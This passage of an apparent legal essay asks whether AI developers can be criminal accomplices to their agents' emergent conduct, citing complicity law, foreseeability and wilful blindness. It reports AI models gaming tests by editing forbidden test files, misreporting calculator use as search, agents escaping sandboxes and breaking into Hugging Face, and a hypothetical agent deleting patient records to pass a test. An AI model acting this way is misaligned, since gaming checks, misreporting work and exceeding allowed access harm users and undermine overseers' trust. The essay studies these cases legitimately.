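The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the risk in testing matches the risk in use, but either assumption may be false. If the agent deletes records only when it finds a forgotten password, almost all the risk falls on clients who have left one exposed, and the total depends on how many of them there are. Still, the developer of a widely used system can be practically certain that a rare event will happen to somebody, without knowing when or to whom. Whether criminal law should treat this as knowledge of the crime is a separate question.

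The formula requires a probability, which is hard to measure for behaviour the developer has never seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate it. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in every few thousand attempts, so they measured the probability of a bad answer to each request instead of just recording whether one occurred. Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. They took the ten highest probabilities in a small sample and plotted them on a scale where the extremes of many distributions fall roughly along a straight line. They then extended the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger sample.

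In their main test, Jones and colleagues asked models for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 900 requests they predicted the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Though imprecise, such forecasts can help a developer judge whether to worry. Across all their settings, the method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, though they cautioned that a model might act differently outside such a test. They did not test what happens when people start using a model in new ways.

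OpenAI has tried to forecast a new model's behaviour from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. An automated grader counted how often the new replies contained misbehaviour. OpenAI published the work in June 2026, the month before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

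OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports predictions of how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying to users about the use of tools. The researchers fixed these predictions before looking at the real figures, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Across several releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Where they could compare the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes, while the usual tests did so for seven.

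The forecasts for GPT-5.4 overall, however, were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in every 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They mostly blamed differences between the simulation and the real product, which they thought engineers could fix.

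OpenAI also says the method cannot measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. ChatGPT handles far more conversations than that, so some failures will be too rare to forecast this way but will still happen.

### Predicting the form and the damage

Developers can partly predict how a model will cheat, because models tend to cheat in the same ways. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating they saw on larger projects with contradictory tests into four methods. Editing the tests, which the instructions forbade, accounted for more than 79% of the Claude models' cheating. GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods, including redefining "equal" so that any answer would match the expected one. A developer that had read this research could make the test files read-only to prevent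 edits, but Zhong and colleagues found that this did not stop the other methods.

New forms of unexpected behaviour still appear, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 in 2025. OpenAI later concluded that an automated search through simulated conversations would have found it before release. The search would have observed the behaviour in simulation rather than predicted it, but the difference may not matter for a foreseeability test. A developer that could have found a behaviour through reasonable testing cannot easily claim it was unforeseeable. That claim is stronger for behaviour that appears only in a client's own systems, which the developer cannot search in advance.

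Evidence about severity is the weakest and has changed the fastest. In 2025 METR thought the cheating it had seen was "relatively benign (if annoying)" and could do much harm only in rather contrived situations. A year later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do, sometimes egregiously. For example, agents broke out of restricted computing environments and used security holes to reach the internet. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken such extreme steps to gain long-term power.

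Jones and colleagues counted how often a behaviour occurs, as did OpenAI, but neither tried to forecast damage. The harm from one occurrence depends largely on what the system can access. Before release, a developer can measure how readily an agent deletes data, but the customer usually decides which database to connect it to.

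## Can there be an accomplice when the one who acts is a machine?

An accomplice shares in a crime that someone else committed. When an AI system acts on its own, there may be no such person, so better forecasts of its behaviour would not be enough to make a developer an accomplice.

In 2015 a Swiss art project ran a program called Random Darknet Shopper, which received $100 in bitcoin every week and spent it on an online marketplace whose sellers posted the goods to a gallery. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) points out that a human shopper could have faced prosecution in the United States. The paper also describes a harder, hypothetical case in which developers build a program to buy necessities for college dorms. The program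 learns from its users that other websites are cheaper and that some people define necessities broadly, and it buys Ecstasy, which the developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

A serious crime normally consists of a prohibited act and a guilty mind. The shopping program bought an illegal drug, so there is a prohibited act. But Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that the law regards an AI system as property. Property has no guilty mind and cannot stand trial. If there is no crime, the developers cannot be accomplices. The Hong Kong approach, which makes each member of a joint enterprise liable for their own participation, does not help much, because it still requires people who agreed to commit a crime.

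### Hallevy's three models

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) offers three models of liability for crimes involving AI systems. Under "perpetration via another", the programmer or user commits the crime and the AI system is only the means. Under "direct liability", the system itself is guilty. The "natural-probable-consequence" model applies the American rule on unplanned crimes.

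Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, retells Hallevy's example of a rule borrowed from complicity law. In his telling, a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory mistook a worker for a threat to its task, calculated that the quickest solution was to push him into a nearby machine, and killed him. The death happened in 1981, when a factory robot could hardly have made such a calculation, but the story works as a hypothetical. Nobody had programmed the robot to kill. Hallevy would hold its programmers or users liable if they should have expected the offence as a natural and probable consequence of what they did.

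He applies the model to two kinds of programmer. One is merely careless and had no criminal aim. Hallevy would convict her only of an offence for which negligence is enough. The other sets out to commit a crime through the system, which then commits a different one. He would convict her of the unplanned crime as if she had intended it. Neither programmer fits the five findings from *People v. Prettyman*:

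| What the jury must find | Careless programmer | Programmer who planned another crime |
|---|---|---|
| She knew of the principal's unlawful purpose | No: nobody had one | No: the only unlawful purpose was her own |
| She intended a target crime | No | Yes |
| She helped or encouraged the principal | No: there was no principal | No: she committed the target crime herself, using a machine |
| The principal committed a different crime | No: a machine cannot commit one | No, for the same reason |
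| The further crime was foreseeable | Yes | Yes |

The careless programmer would be better off than Luparello because she would face only a negligence offence, which answers Justice Wiener's complaint about unequal mental states. But the model then adds nothing to existing negligence offences. If negligent homicide covers the factory death, prosecutors can charge it without mentioning accomplices, and they have nothing to charge if the offence has no negligence version, as is usual for theft or breaking into a computer. Kingston comes close to this conclusion when he notes that the ordinary rule applies only to an accomplice who was aware of some criminal scheme. He also doubts that prosecutors could use that rule for offences requiring knowledge if the program had a lawful purpose.

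The second programmer does have a criminal scheme. Suppose a burglar sends a robot into a house to steal jewellery, and the robot kills the householder. The burglar committed the burglary himself, using the robot as a tool, so he is not an accomplice to it. The rule for convicting him of the killing looks more like what Kadish calls the lesser-crime doctrine than like complicity. Under that doctrine, some courts have convicted a person who was committing one crime of a second crime, even though he lacked the state of mind the second requires. Kadish considers the doctrine arbitrary because being at fault for one crime does not show fault for a more serious one.

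Hallevy's version is also harsher than *Luparello* in one respect, because it would make the burglar guilty of an intentional killing even though nobody intended to kill. In *Luparello*, the gunman did intend to kill. The burglar's robot is more like the insane gunman in Wiener's hypothetical, for whose act Luparello might not have been liable.

Direct liability would make the machine itself the principal that complicity requires. Kingston gives the example of a self-driving car that breaks the speed limit. Speeding requires no guilty mind, so Hallevy sees no obstacle to convicting the program. For murder or hacking, however, a court would have to find that the machine had intent. Hallevy thinks this is possible in principle and compares AI systems to corporations, which courts already convict. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, labels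 him "the AI 'Believer'", but in the preface to a later book Hallevy wrote that perhaps no criminal liability should fall on such systems yet, and called such liability an "odd consequence" of the present definitions of criminal law.

Convicting a machine would raise questions that don't arise with human defendants. Kingston asks whether a malfunctioning program could plead insanity, whether one infected with a virus could plead intoxication, and whom the court would punish. Until legislatures or courts accept that a machine can be guilty, the natural-probable-consequence model has no principal offender.

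### Innocent agents

Criminal law already covers people who use a blameless agent to commit a crime. If a man tricks a messenger into delivering poison, or orders his dog to attack a neighbour, the innocent agent rule makes him the principal. Prosecutors do not need to prove that the messenger or the dog is guilty.

In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) thinks even this rule is unnecessary for machines. The rule covers someone who uses another person as an instrument, but an AI system is already an instrument. Whoever deliberately uses it to commit a crime is therefore a direct perpetrator, as if he had pulled a trigger. Coco admits that the distinction has little practical effect, because the person is guilty as a perpetrator on either view.

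American federal law has a broader rule. Section 2(b) of title 18 of the United States Code punishes as a principal anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if he or another person performed it directly. This fits machines better than most complicity rules do. Because the test is hypothetical, prosecutors do not have to show that whoever or whatever performed the act was guilty of anything.

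But neither rule covers most emergent behaviour, because both normally require intent. The dog's owner is guilty of assault because he gave the order. If the dog slips its lead and bites someone, he may have been careless, but he did not use the dog to commit an assault. Congress added "willfully" to section 2(b) in 1951, and federal courts generally require the defendant to have had the state of mind needed for the underlying offence. The developer in the traffic example did not wilfully cause a break-in, even if any reasonable developer would have foreseen one.

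Defendants have already argued that they were not responsible for what their own computers did. Kingston describes two British cases involving Trojans, malicious programs that hide on a computer and can take it over. One defendant had indecent pictures of children on a machine that turned out to contain eleven Trojans. Another, a teenager, said that a Trojan had used his computer to launch an attack and then wiped itself. Both defences succeeded, even though the computers had apparently done the prohibited thing.

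Prosecutors could reply that certainty should count as intent. Coco notes a proposal to infer intent when the user of a weapon is virtually certain of the unlawful result. A developer whose agent will run a million times may be practically certain that it will destroy somebody's data, but a car maker is just as certain that people will die in its cars next year, and nobody thinks it intends those deaths. The argument is stronger when the behaviour is frequent. o3 always cheated on the METR task, so anyone who set it that task again could hardly deny knowing that it would cheat.

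### Finding intent in the machine's behaviour

AI systems pursue goals in ways that others can observe. The coding agent in the dental clinic example deleted patient records so that a test would pass. If an employee had done this, a jury could easily conclude that he meant to delete them.

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use such observations as evidence. Their framework, Operational Agency, examines a system after something has gone wrong, taking its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A second tool maps how the system interacted with the people and companies around it, so that a court can divide the blame among those who developed, adapted, deployed and used it without making the system a legal person.

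Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user's request was too general to show that he knew about the copying or intended it, and the developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses. They would have the court examine the human choices behind the agents' actions, such as what the developer rewarded and which safeguards it left out.

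This is a sensible way to gather evidence of carelessness, and sometimes of recklessness, but it is less useful for establishing intent. When a system games its objective, the clearer the system's own goal is, the less that goal may reveal about what its designers wanted. According to o3's answers to METR, its plan to cheat went against the user's intention. A court might accept those answers as a machine's version of knowledge, but they would not show that anyone at OpenAI knew of the plan.

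Mukherjee and Chang compare their legal fiction to the Roman law of slavery. A slave was not a legal person, but the master was liable for business the slave did on his orders, and for other business up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage. The master owed money, however, and a fiction is a weaker basis for convicting someone of a crime than for holding him liable for a debt. The case studies in *Operational Agency* come from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust.

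Abbott and Sarch consider punishing AI systems themselves for "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person but nobody can trace it to a culpable human. They argue that the idea is coherent, because courts already convict corporations, which have no minds of their own either, sometimes for failures that are hard to attribute to any individual. Punishing AI might also deter developers and owners and express condemnation of the harm. Abbott and Sarch still decide against it, because it would require radical legal changes, might harm innocent people connected with the system, and could encourage claims that AI systems should have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

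A simpler proposal also compares AI with corporations. American federal law allows courts to convict a company of a crime that an employee committed on its behalf. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, proposes applying this to AI. Whoever deploys a model would be liable as if they had taken the model's actions themselves. If the offence requires intent, the court would decide whether the model had it, even if nobody at the company did. The rule would cover a person who runs a downloaded model at home, but not a developer whose model somebody else deploys.

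One commenter objected that if his dog bites someone, he should pay the medical bills, but it would be "deranged" to treat him as if he had intentionally bitten the victim himself. The post's author replied that AI is much more like an employee than a dog. Another commenter pointed out that prosecutors seldom charge a company over a single crime by an ordinary employee, so treating AI as an employee might change little. Someone answered that prosecutors could at least charge the employee, who would probably also lose his job and with it his access to the company's equipment.

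The comparison with corporate liability fails because courts usually convict a company by attributing to it the guilty mind of a human being. With an AI system, there is no such human mind to attribute, so a court would first have to decide that a machine can intend a crime. The proposal is therefore Hallevy's direct liability with the company taking the punishment, and it makes the company guilty without any finding about what its staff foresaw or should have foreseen.

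### Does a machine's act break the chain?

All these proposals try to connect the developer to something another actor did. Under Kadish's 1985 theory of complicity, that connection may be unnecessary. *Accomplice Liability* (Capps, 2020) illustrates the theory with a theft. Alice pays Peter to slip Violet's wallet into Alice's purse while Alice distracts Violet. Alice's payment led to the theft, but Peter's voluntary act came in between, and criminal law does not normally treat one person as causing what another freely chooses to do. On this view, Alice did not commit the theft, and a court can convict her only by using the doctrine of complicity to hold her responsible for Peter's crime.

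If Peter programs a drone to take the wallet, he commits the theft himself. The drone makes no free choice, so nothing interrupts the chain of causes from his act to the theft. If an AI system also makes no free choice, the developer may be a direct cause of what it does, and a court would not need complicity law.

Kadish returned to the idea in 1997 with two driving examples. In one, a man drives over a mountain road in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes. Rain falls, the road freezes, and he skids into a hitchhiker. In the other, a father lends his car to his reckless son, who has not learned to drive and causes a fatal accident. Most people would blame the father less than the son, but they would not blame the first driver any less because the accident also depended on rain, frost and a hitchhiker. Kadish attributed this difference to the person who came between the father and the death,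 not to probability, since each extra condition made the first accident less likely too. He summarised the traditional view as "human actions cause, they are not caused", but did not find it fully convincing "on a rational level" and suspected that it was a product of evolution.

If an AI system is more like the ice than the son, developers lose an excuse. But prosecutors must still prove that the developer had the state of mind the crime requires, as they must for any direct perpetrator, so foreseeability could no longer stand in for intent. A developer that recklessly releases a system which kills someone could be guilty of manslaughter. But if a statute punishes only intentional access to a computer, the traffic developer is not guilty of the break-in, however foreseeable it was. Foreseeability still matters, because courts use it to decide whether an intervening event was too remote,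 but prosecutors would have to prove it in addition to any required intent.

Kadish's account gives little support to a defence lawyer who argues that a system which learns is more like the son because its behaviour is unpredictable. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) describe a self-driving car as partly an engineer's product and partly a self-taught machine, and argue that neither its makers nor its users can foresee everything it will do. But Kadish did not base people's special status on unpredictability, and thought they "aren't all that unpredictable". A developer may well escape liability for an act nobody could have foreseen, but for the same reason it would escape liability for a freak accident.

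A more serious reply is that Kadish's rule does not describe what courts do. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) examines English cases on intervening acts. The House of Lords did apply the rule in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, holding that a drug supplier had not caused the death of a user who injected himself. But an attacker who uses a hostage as a shield can be responsible for her death even if a police officer fires the fatal shot. The officer's act is still voluntary enough to support a civil claim for negligence. Courts have also often held attackers responsible when victims died after negligent treatment of their wounds.

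In *R v Wallace*, a woman threw acid over her former lover as he slept. He suffered constant pain and extreme disfigurement, and doctors in Belgium later ended his life at his request. The Court of Appeal said the jury should decide whether it had been reasonably foreseeable that he would commit suicide because of his injuries. The jury did not convict her of murder. His decision seems clearly deliberate, yet it did not automatically break the chain of causation.

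*Novus Actus and Beyond* concludes that an accomplice can be a cause of the crime, and that the complicity rules modify and sometimes limit his responsibility rather than fill a gap in causation. For other intervening acts, courts should weigh several factors, including whether the defendant's conduct created the kind of risk that the law he broke was meant to prevent. On this account, the absence of a human between the developer and the harm would not settle whether the developer is responsible. Training and releasing an AI model usually breaks no law, so a court would first have to identify what the developer did wrong.

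Capps goes further and argues that a person can be guilty of a crime only by committing it, so Alice is a thief in her own right. He recalls the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's charge that President Truman committed massacres by ordering the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Her critics denied that the bombings were massacres, but Capps knows of nobody who seriously argued that the pilots had committed them instead of Truman. If he is right, it matters much less whether the developer acted through a person or a machine. Bazargan-Forward, in *Complicity*, also thinks that causation can explain ordinary cases, but keeps a separate kind of complicity based on "agency-relations" between agents. It is hard to see how a company could have such a relation with its own product.

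### Commanders and autonomous weapons

International lawyers have faced the same problem with weapons that select their own targets. Coco imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has misidentified civilians as fighters before. The weapon classifies a school as an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers.

The general's liability may depend on the court. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, so under that standard he could be guilty as a direct perpetrator. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. Foreseeing a risk would probably not be enough there, because the general would have to mean to hit civilians or be aware that this would happen "in the ordinary course of events".

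Because intent is difficult to prove, some scholars have turned to the third form of joint criminal enterprise from *Tadić*, which covers foreseeable crimes outside a common plan. Coco points out that a developer may have finished work years before anyone uses the weapon, so prosecutors would struggle to prove a shared criminal plan. His more basic objection is that the doctrine requires somebody to commit the further crime, and nobody has if the conduct is entirely a machine's. Aiding and abetting has the same problem unless people commit the crime, as when a government arbitrarily detains people whom an AI system has flagged by ethnicity and religion. An intelligence officer who oversaw the system's development could then be an accomplice, depending on whether the court requires a purpose to assist or only knowledge.

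Superior responsibility looks more promising because it does not require that the commander helped with or wanted the crime. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander can be guilty if he "should have known" that forces under his effective control were committing crimes and he failed to take reasonable measures against those crimes. This is close to a foreseeability test. But the doctrine applies to crimes by subordinates, and Coco doubts that a weapon can be a subordinate or commit a crime. Effective control would also be hard to prove if the system acts faster than anyone can supervise it. Coco accepts that a commander can be liable when human subordinates misuse an AI system.

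Some commentators treat superior responsibility as a separate offence of failing in one's duty, rather than as a way of sharing in subordinates' crimes. Coco suggests that, read this way, it could become a general duty to take feasible steps against certain crimes, even when AI systems are involved, though the law would have to change considerably. A commander who failed to control an AI weapon would then be guilty of that failure, and prosecutors would not need to show that the weapon had committed a crime.

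## Where else does the comparison between accomplice and developer fail?

Even if a court accepted that a machine could be a principal, the comparison would still fail, because the lookout had already joined a burglary when the killing happened, whereas a developer training an AI model is normally acting lawfully. Less serious differences concern what a large company knows, how it finds out and what it can do after release. A court could allow for these by changing the test.

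### No crime to begin with

The rules on unplanned crimes all start from a planned crime, which the Nuffield Foundation (2016) called "crime A" in its summary of the old English law. These rules don't fit a developer that trains an agent to write booking software, because the developer hasn't planned a crime.

Judges who defend these rules rely heavily on the accomplice's choice to join a crime, and burglary has no value that the law needs to protect. It is good if fear of a murder charge deters a lookout, but patients may lose a great deal if fear of prosecution stops a company from releasing a useful medical model.

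Recklessness and negligence, as the Model Penal Code defines them, require an unjustifiable risk, so a court has to consider what the defendant was trying to achieve. The foresight and foreseeability tests for accomplices have no such requirement, because nobody can justify the risks of a crime like armed robbery. If courts applied these tests to a lawful business, it could be guilty whenever a known risk came true, however small the risk and however useful the business.

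Prosecutors might reply that some developers do commit a crime first. A company that builds a model for extortion gangs has joined their crimes, and the ordinary rules could cover whatever else the gangs foreseeably do. But few developers are in that position. A more ordinary company might have broken the law during training, for example by copying pirated books, but that crime would not help prosecutors if the model later broke into a city's traffic-control computers. The break-in would not be a consequence of the copying, since the model would have been just as likely to do it if the company had paid for the books.

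A legislature could supply a more relevant crime by making it an offence to release an agent without certain safety tests. Harm that the tests would have prevented would then follow naturally from the offence. This is the most promising reply, but it makes complicity unnecessary, because the legislature could simply punish the company for skipping the tests, and punish it more if someone was hurt.

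Ordinary complicity, which does not require an unplanned crime, is not much help to prosecutors either. It requires intention, which Just Security points out is hard to prove against the developer of a tool with so many legitimate uses. *State v. McVay*, the ship's boiler case, involved a lawful business, but the charge rested on what Kelley allegedly knew, not on a rule about unplanned crimes.

### Certain of the total, unsure of the case

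A developer often foresees the total harm across many runs, whereas the lookout foresaw what one partner might do on one night. The developer of the coding agent that destroys data once in 100,000 runs can be practically certain that a million runs will include at least one such incident, but cannot say which client will be harmed.

Lawyers use the term "statistical knowledge" for knowing that an activity will harm someone without knowing whom. *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), by the American law professor Kenneth Simons, contrasts it with knowing that one's act will harm a particular person. A company that starts a huge construction project may be sure from past experience that some workers will die. A driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and keeps going is sure that he will hit her. Most people think that only the driver kills knowingly, even if the company is just as certain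 of a death. Simons gave a qualified defence of this intuition. He thought that when harm is certain only because someone carries out an activity on a large scale, the certainty does not by itself make that person as blameworthy as the driver.

A builder or developer cannot be excused just because the victim is unknown. Someone who puts one poisoned bottle on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will drink from it, and no court would accept that as a defence to murder. The difference is that the poisoner has no good reason to put any customer at risk, whereas the builder may have a good reason to expose each worker to a small risk, and the developer may have one for each run of its agent.

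Letting guilt depend on how often an agent is used also creates a problem. Suppose two developers sell the same agent with the same safeguards. One developer's customers run it 100 times in total, so the chance that it destroys anyone's data is about 0.1%. The other's customers run it a million times, so at least one such incident is almost certain. If that near-certainty counted as knowledge, the large developer would be guilty of knowingly destroying data, while the small one would at most have taken a risk, although both exposed each customer to the same danger. The large developer could avoid the charge by splitting itself into 10,000 small companies.

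American tort law makes a similar distinction. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, would count near-certainty of harm as intent only when the defendant knows that he will harm a particular person or someone in a small group in one place. Car makers can estimate how many people will die in their cars each year, but those people are neither identifiable nor few, and the cars are useful. The law therefore does not treat the makers as intending the deaths.

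Volume still matters, because it affects which precautions are worth taking. Suppose a $500,000 safeguard would prevent every incident, and each incident costs a client $200,000. For the small developer, the expected loss is $200 (one thousandth of an incident), so leaving out the safeguard is reasonable. For the large developer, the expected loss is $2 million (ten incidents). If its staff knew the figures and left out the safeguard anyway, a prosecutor could call the risk unjustifiable.

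Indiana prosecutors took this approach against Ford, Just Security recounts, charging the company with reckless homicide, not murder, after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew about a dangerous flaw and disregarded it to save money. The jury acquitted Ford, which suggests that recklessness is hard to prove against a manufacturer even when it knew of a risk.

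For most emergent behaviour, then, statistical knowledge suggests a recklessness test that includes whether the risk was justified. Some cases are closer to the driver's. If the developer's staff know that the agent nearly always deletes records that cause a test to fail, and a client writes in about such records, the staff know what will probably happen to that client as well as the overall rate.

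### When nobody knows the whole

The lookout is one person, but a developer may have thousands of employees. In the dental clinic example, suppose one team had watched the agent search for passwords, the support desk knew that clients often leave administrators' passwords in old settings files, and a third group had read the competitors' reports of wiped databases. If nobody put these facts together, it is unclear whether the developer foresaw that its agent might destroy a client's records.

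Under the First Circuit's approach in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a company can be said to know more than any one of its employees. The appeal concerned unreported cash withdrawals. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough, a customer, handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and wilfully failing to do so was a crime.

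The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted two head tellers of helping it. The appeal court upheld the instruction because companies divide knowledge into small components, and it did not want a company to escape liability just because no single person had all the information.

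However, besides knowledge, prosecutors had to prove that the bank broke the rule wilfully, either through an employee or through what the trial judge called "flagrant organizational indifference". She told jurors to consider how the bank had informed its staff of the law and checked that they followed it. Evidence also suggested that some employees individually knew all the relevant facts. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury may therefore never have needed to combine different employees' knowledge.

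Another federal appeals court has been less willing to attribute a guilty mind to a company as a whole. In a 2009 decision involving the tobacco company Philip Morris, quoted in a Mondaq article on AI agents and criminal intent, the court said that corporate liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". The article gives the example of a struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to bill the government. The hospital tells the agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law, but the agent starts to inflate the bills. Health care fraud requires someone to act knowingly and wilfully. The hospital's staff were at worst careless, and the carelessness of several employees cannot be combined into an intent to defraud.

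The collective knowledge idea makes some sense for a reporting requirement, which is a set of facts, because a bank can be said to have all of them if its employees have one each. But foresight is a conclusion that somebody has to draw. If nobody at the developer drew it, the scattered facts show only what a well-run company would have realised, which is foreseeability. Applying the idea to emergent behaviour would therefore turn a foresight test into a foreseeability test for companies.

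Combining what different employees knew may be acceptable when the penalty is a fine on the company, which decided how to divide the work and could have required its teams to share what they found. Flagrant indifference is a sensible threshold because it excludes honest failures of communication. It would be much harder to defend convicting an engineer based on what colleagues on other teams knew.

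### The advantage of not looking

A developer partly controls what it can foresee, because rare behaviour tends to show up only in extensive testing. If liability depends on what a developer foresaw, one that tests thoroughly creates evidence against itself, while one that tests little can truthfully say that it never saw the problem. A lookout can also avoid knowledge by not asking what is in his partner's bag, but the public does not rely on lookouts to find out how dangerous burglars are, as it relies on developers to test their models.

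The usual answer is wilful blindness, the rule that people cannot escape a charge requiring knowledge by deliberately avoiding the facts. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company making a deep fryer for an American client, bought a French competitor's fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him it had copied the design, and he did not find the competitor's patent.

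The court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Knowing of a risk and being indifferent to it is not enough. Pentalpha met the test because of what it kept from its lawyer. *Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the standard could apply to all federal crimes involving knowledge.

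The wilful blindness rule would cover some developers. A manager who cancels a planned test after a worrying first result, or tells staff to keep a dangerous setting out of the trials, has taken deliberate action. A developer that runs a small, cheap set of tests probably has not, even if it suspects that more tests would reveal problems. The rule also requires a belief that a fact is highly probable, so the outcome may depend on how the fact is described. A developer may think it highly probable that its agent sometimes exceeds its permissions without thinking it at all probable that the agent will wipe a hospital's records. Wilful blindness therefore covers the worst conduct but leaves a developer some reason to test less.

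A safe harbour, which protects a company that takes certain steps, addresses the incentive more directly. One example is the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect in January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The act bans certain practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can seek its civil penalties. A defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, and cannot seek penalties over an undeployed system.

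The Texas provision is a limited model for criminal law. Many of the act's bans depend on intent, so they would not cover most emergent behaviour. Read literally, the testing clause also protects a company that finds a violation and does nothing. A better version would require the developer to fix the problem or, if it could not, to warn the people at risk.

Under a foresight test, even a well-drafted safe harbour makes prosecution harder, because prosecutors who cannot rely on a developer's own test results lose most of the evidence of what its staff foresaw. This is less of a problem under a foreseeability test, where the court asks what a reasonable developer would have found. Prosecutors can also use published research and competitors' reports, and a developer gains little by skipping the obvious tests. The incentive not to test is therefore a reason to prefer foreseeability to foresight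 for developers, even though foreseeability is the harsher standard for the lookout.

### Leaving quietly

An accomplice who changes his mind in time can sometimes avoid liability. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire's *The State of New Hampshire v. Paul Formella* (2008) shows what he must do. Formella, a high school student, agreed to keep watch while other students stole mathematics exams, and to shout something about a math book up the stairs if anyone came. He and his friends began to feel that this was wrong and went downstairs. When janitors told them to leave the building, they left without telling the thieves.

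The court upheld Formella's conviction. Under the state's statute, which follows the Model Penal Code, an accomplice who withdraws must wholly deprive his help of its effect, warn the police in time or make some other proper effort to prevent the crime. Formella did none of these. He left silently, so the thieves still thought someone was keeping watch, and his help still had an effect. He had to tell them he was leaving early enough for them to reconsider, though he did not have to prevent the theft.

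How much an accomplice must do to withdraw depends on the help he gave. A separate opinion in *Formella* quotes the Code's commentary, under which a person who supplies weapons must do more than announce his withdrawal, and "what is important is that he get back the arms". *N.Y. Penal Law Section 40.10* requires a "substantial effort to prevent" the crime. In the English case *Regina v Becerra and Cooper* (1975), the Court of Appeal held that a burglar who had given his companion a knife had to do something "vastly more effective" than say "Come on, let's go" and climb out of the window.

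A developer is more like the weapons supplier than the student. If it runs the model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet, it can switch the model off, block certain actions or replace the model with a retrained version, much as the supplier can take back the arms. If it has published the model's parameters, other people may have copies that it cannot reach, and deleting its own copy would be like Formella walking out of the school. It could warn users and the authorities and publish a safer version, but a court would have to decide whether that counted as a proper effort.

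The comparison also fails on timing. An accomplice must withdraw before the crime to have a defence, and a lookout knows roughly when the burglary will happen. A developer may first learn of its agent's behaviour when a client reports missing records. Withdrawal is then too late for that incident but can still prevent later ones, which suggests treating it as a continuing duty as well as a defence. A developer that learns of the danger and leaves the agent running has made a new decision with better information than it had at release, and a court can judge that decision separately. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it may have no later decision to make of comparable effect, so the court would have to examine the original release more closely.

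In *Regina v Robinson* (2000), the English Court of Appeal said that a person who initiates a crime can withdraw from it only in exceptional circumstances. This rule does not fit a developer that started a lawful project. Prosecutors could cite it by arguing that the developer, having built the agent, initiated whatever the agent did. But the target crime is again missing, and a company that never joined a criminal plan has nothing to withdraw from.

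### Reasons to expect more of a developer

Other differences count against the developer. A developer chooses the model's training data and rewards, whereas the lookout did not bring up his partner or form his character. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that a common kind of reward training made models game their objectives more often. Kadish argued for limiting complicity partly because he thought the law should be slow to make one adult responsible for another's choices. That reason has little force when the developer shaped the system that made the choice.

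A developer also profits from its agent, though profit is weaker evidence than it may seem. Just Security compares two American prosecutions. Employees of Backpage, a classified ads website, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two company officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. The government dropped that case four days into the trial.

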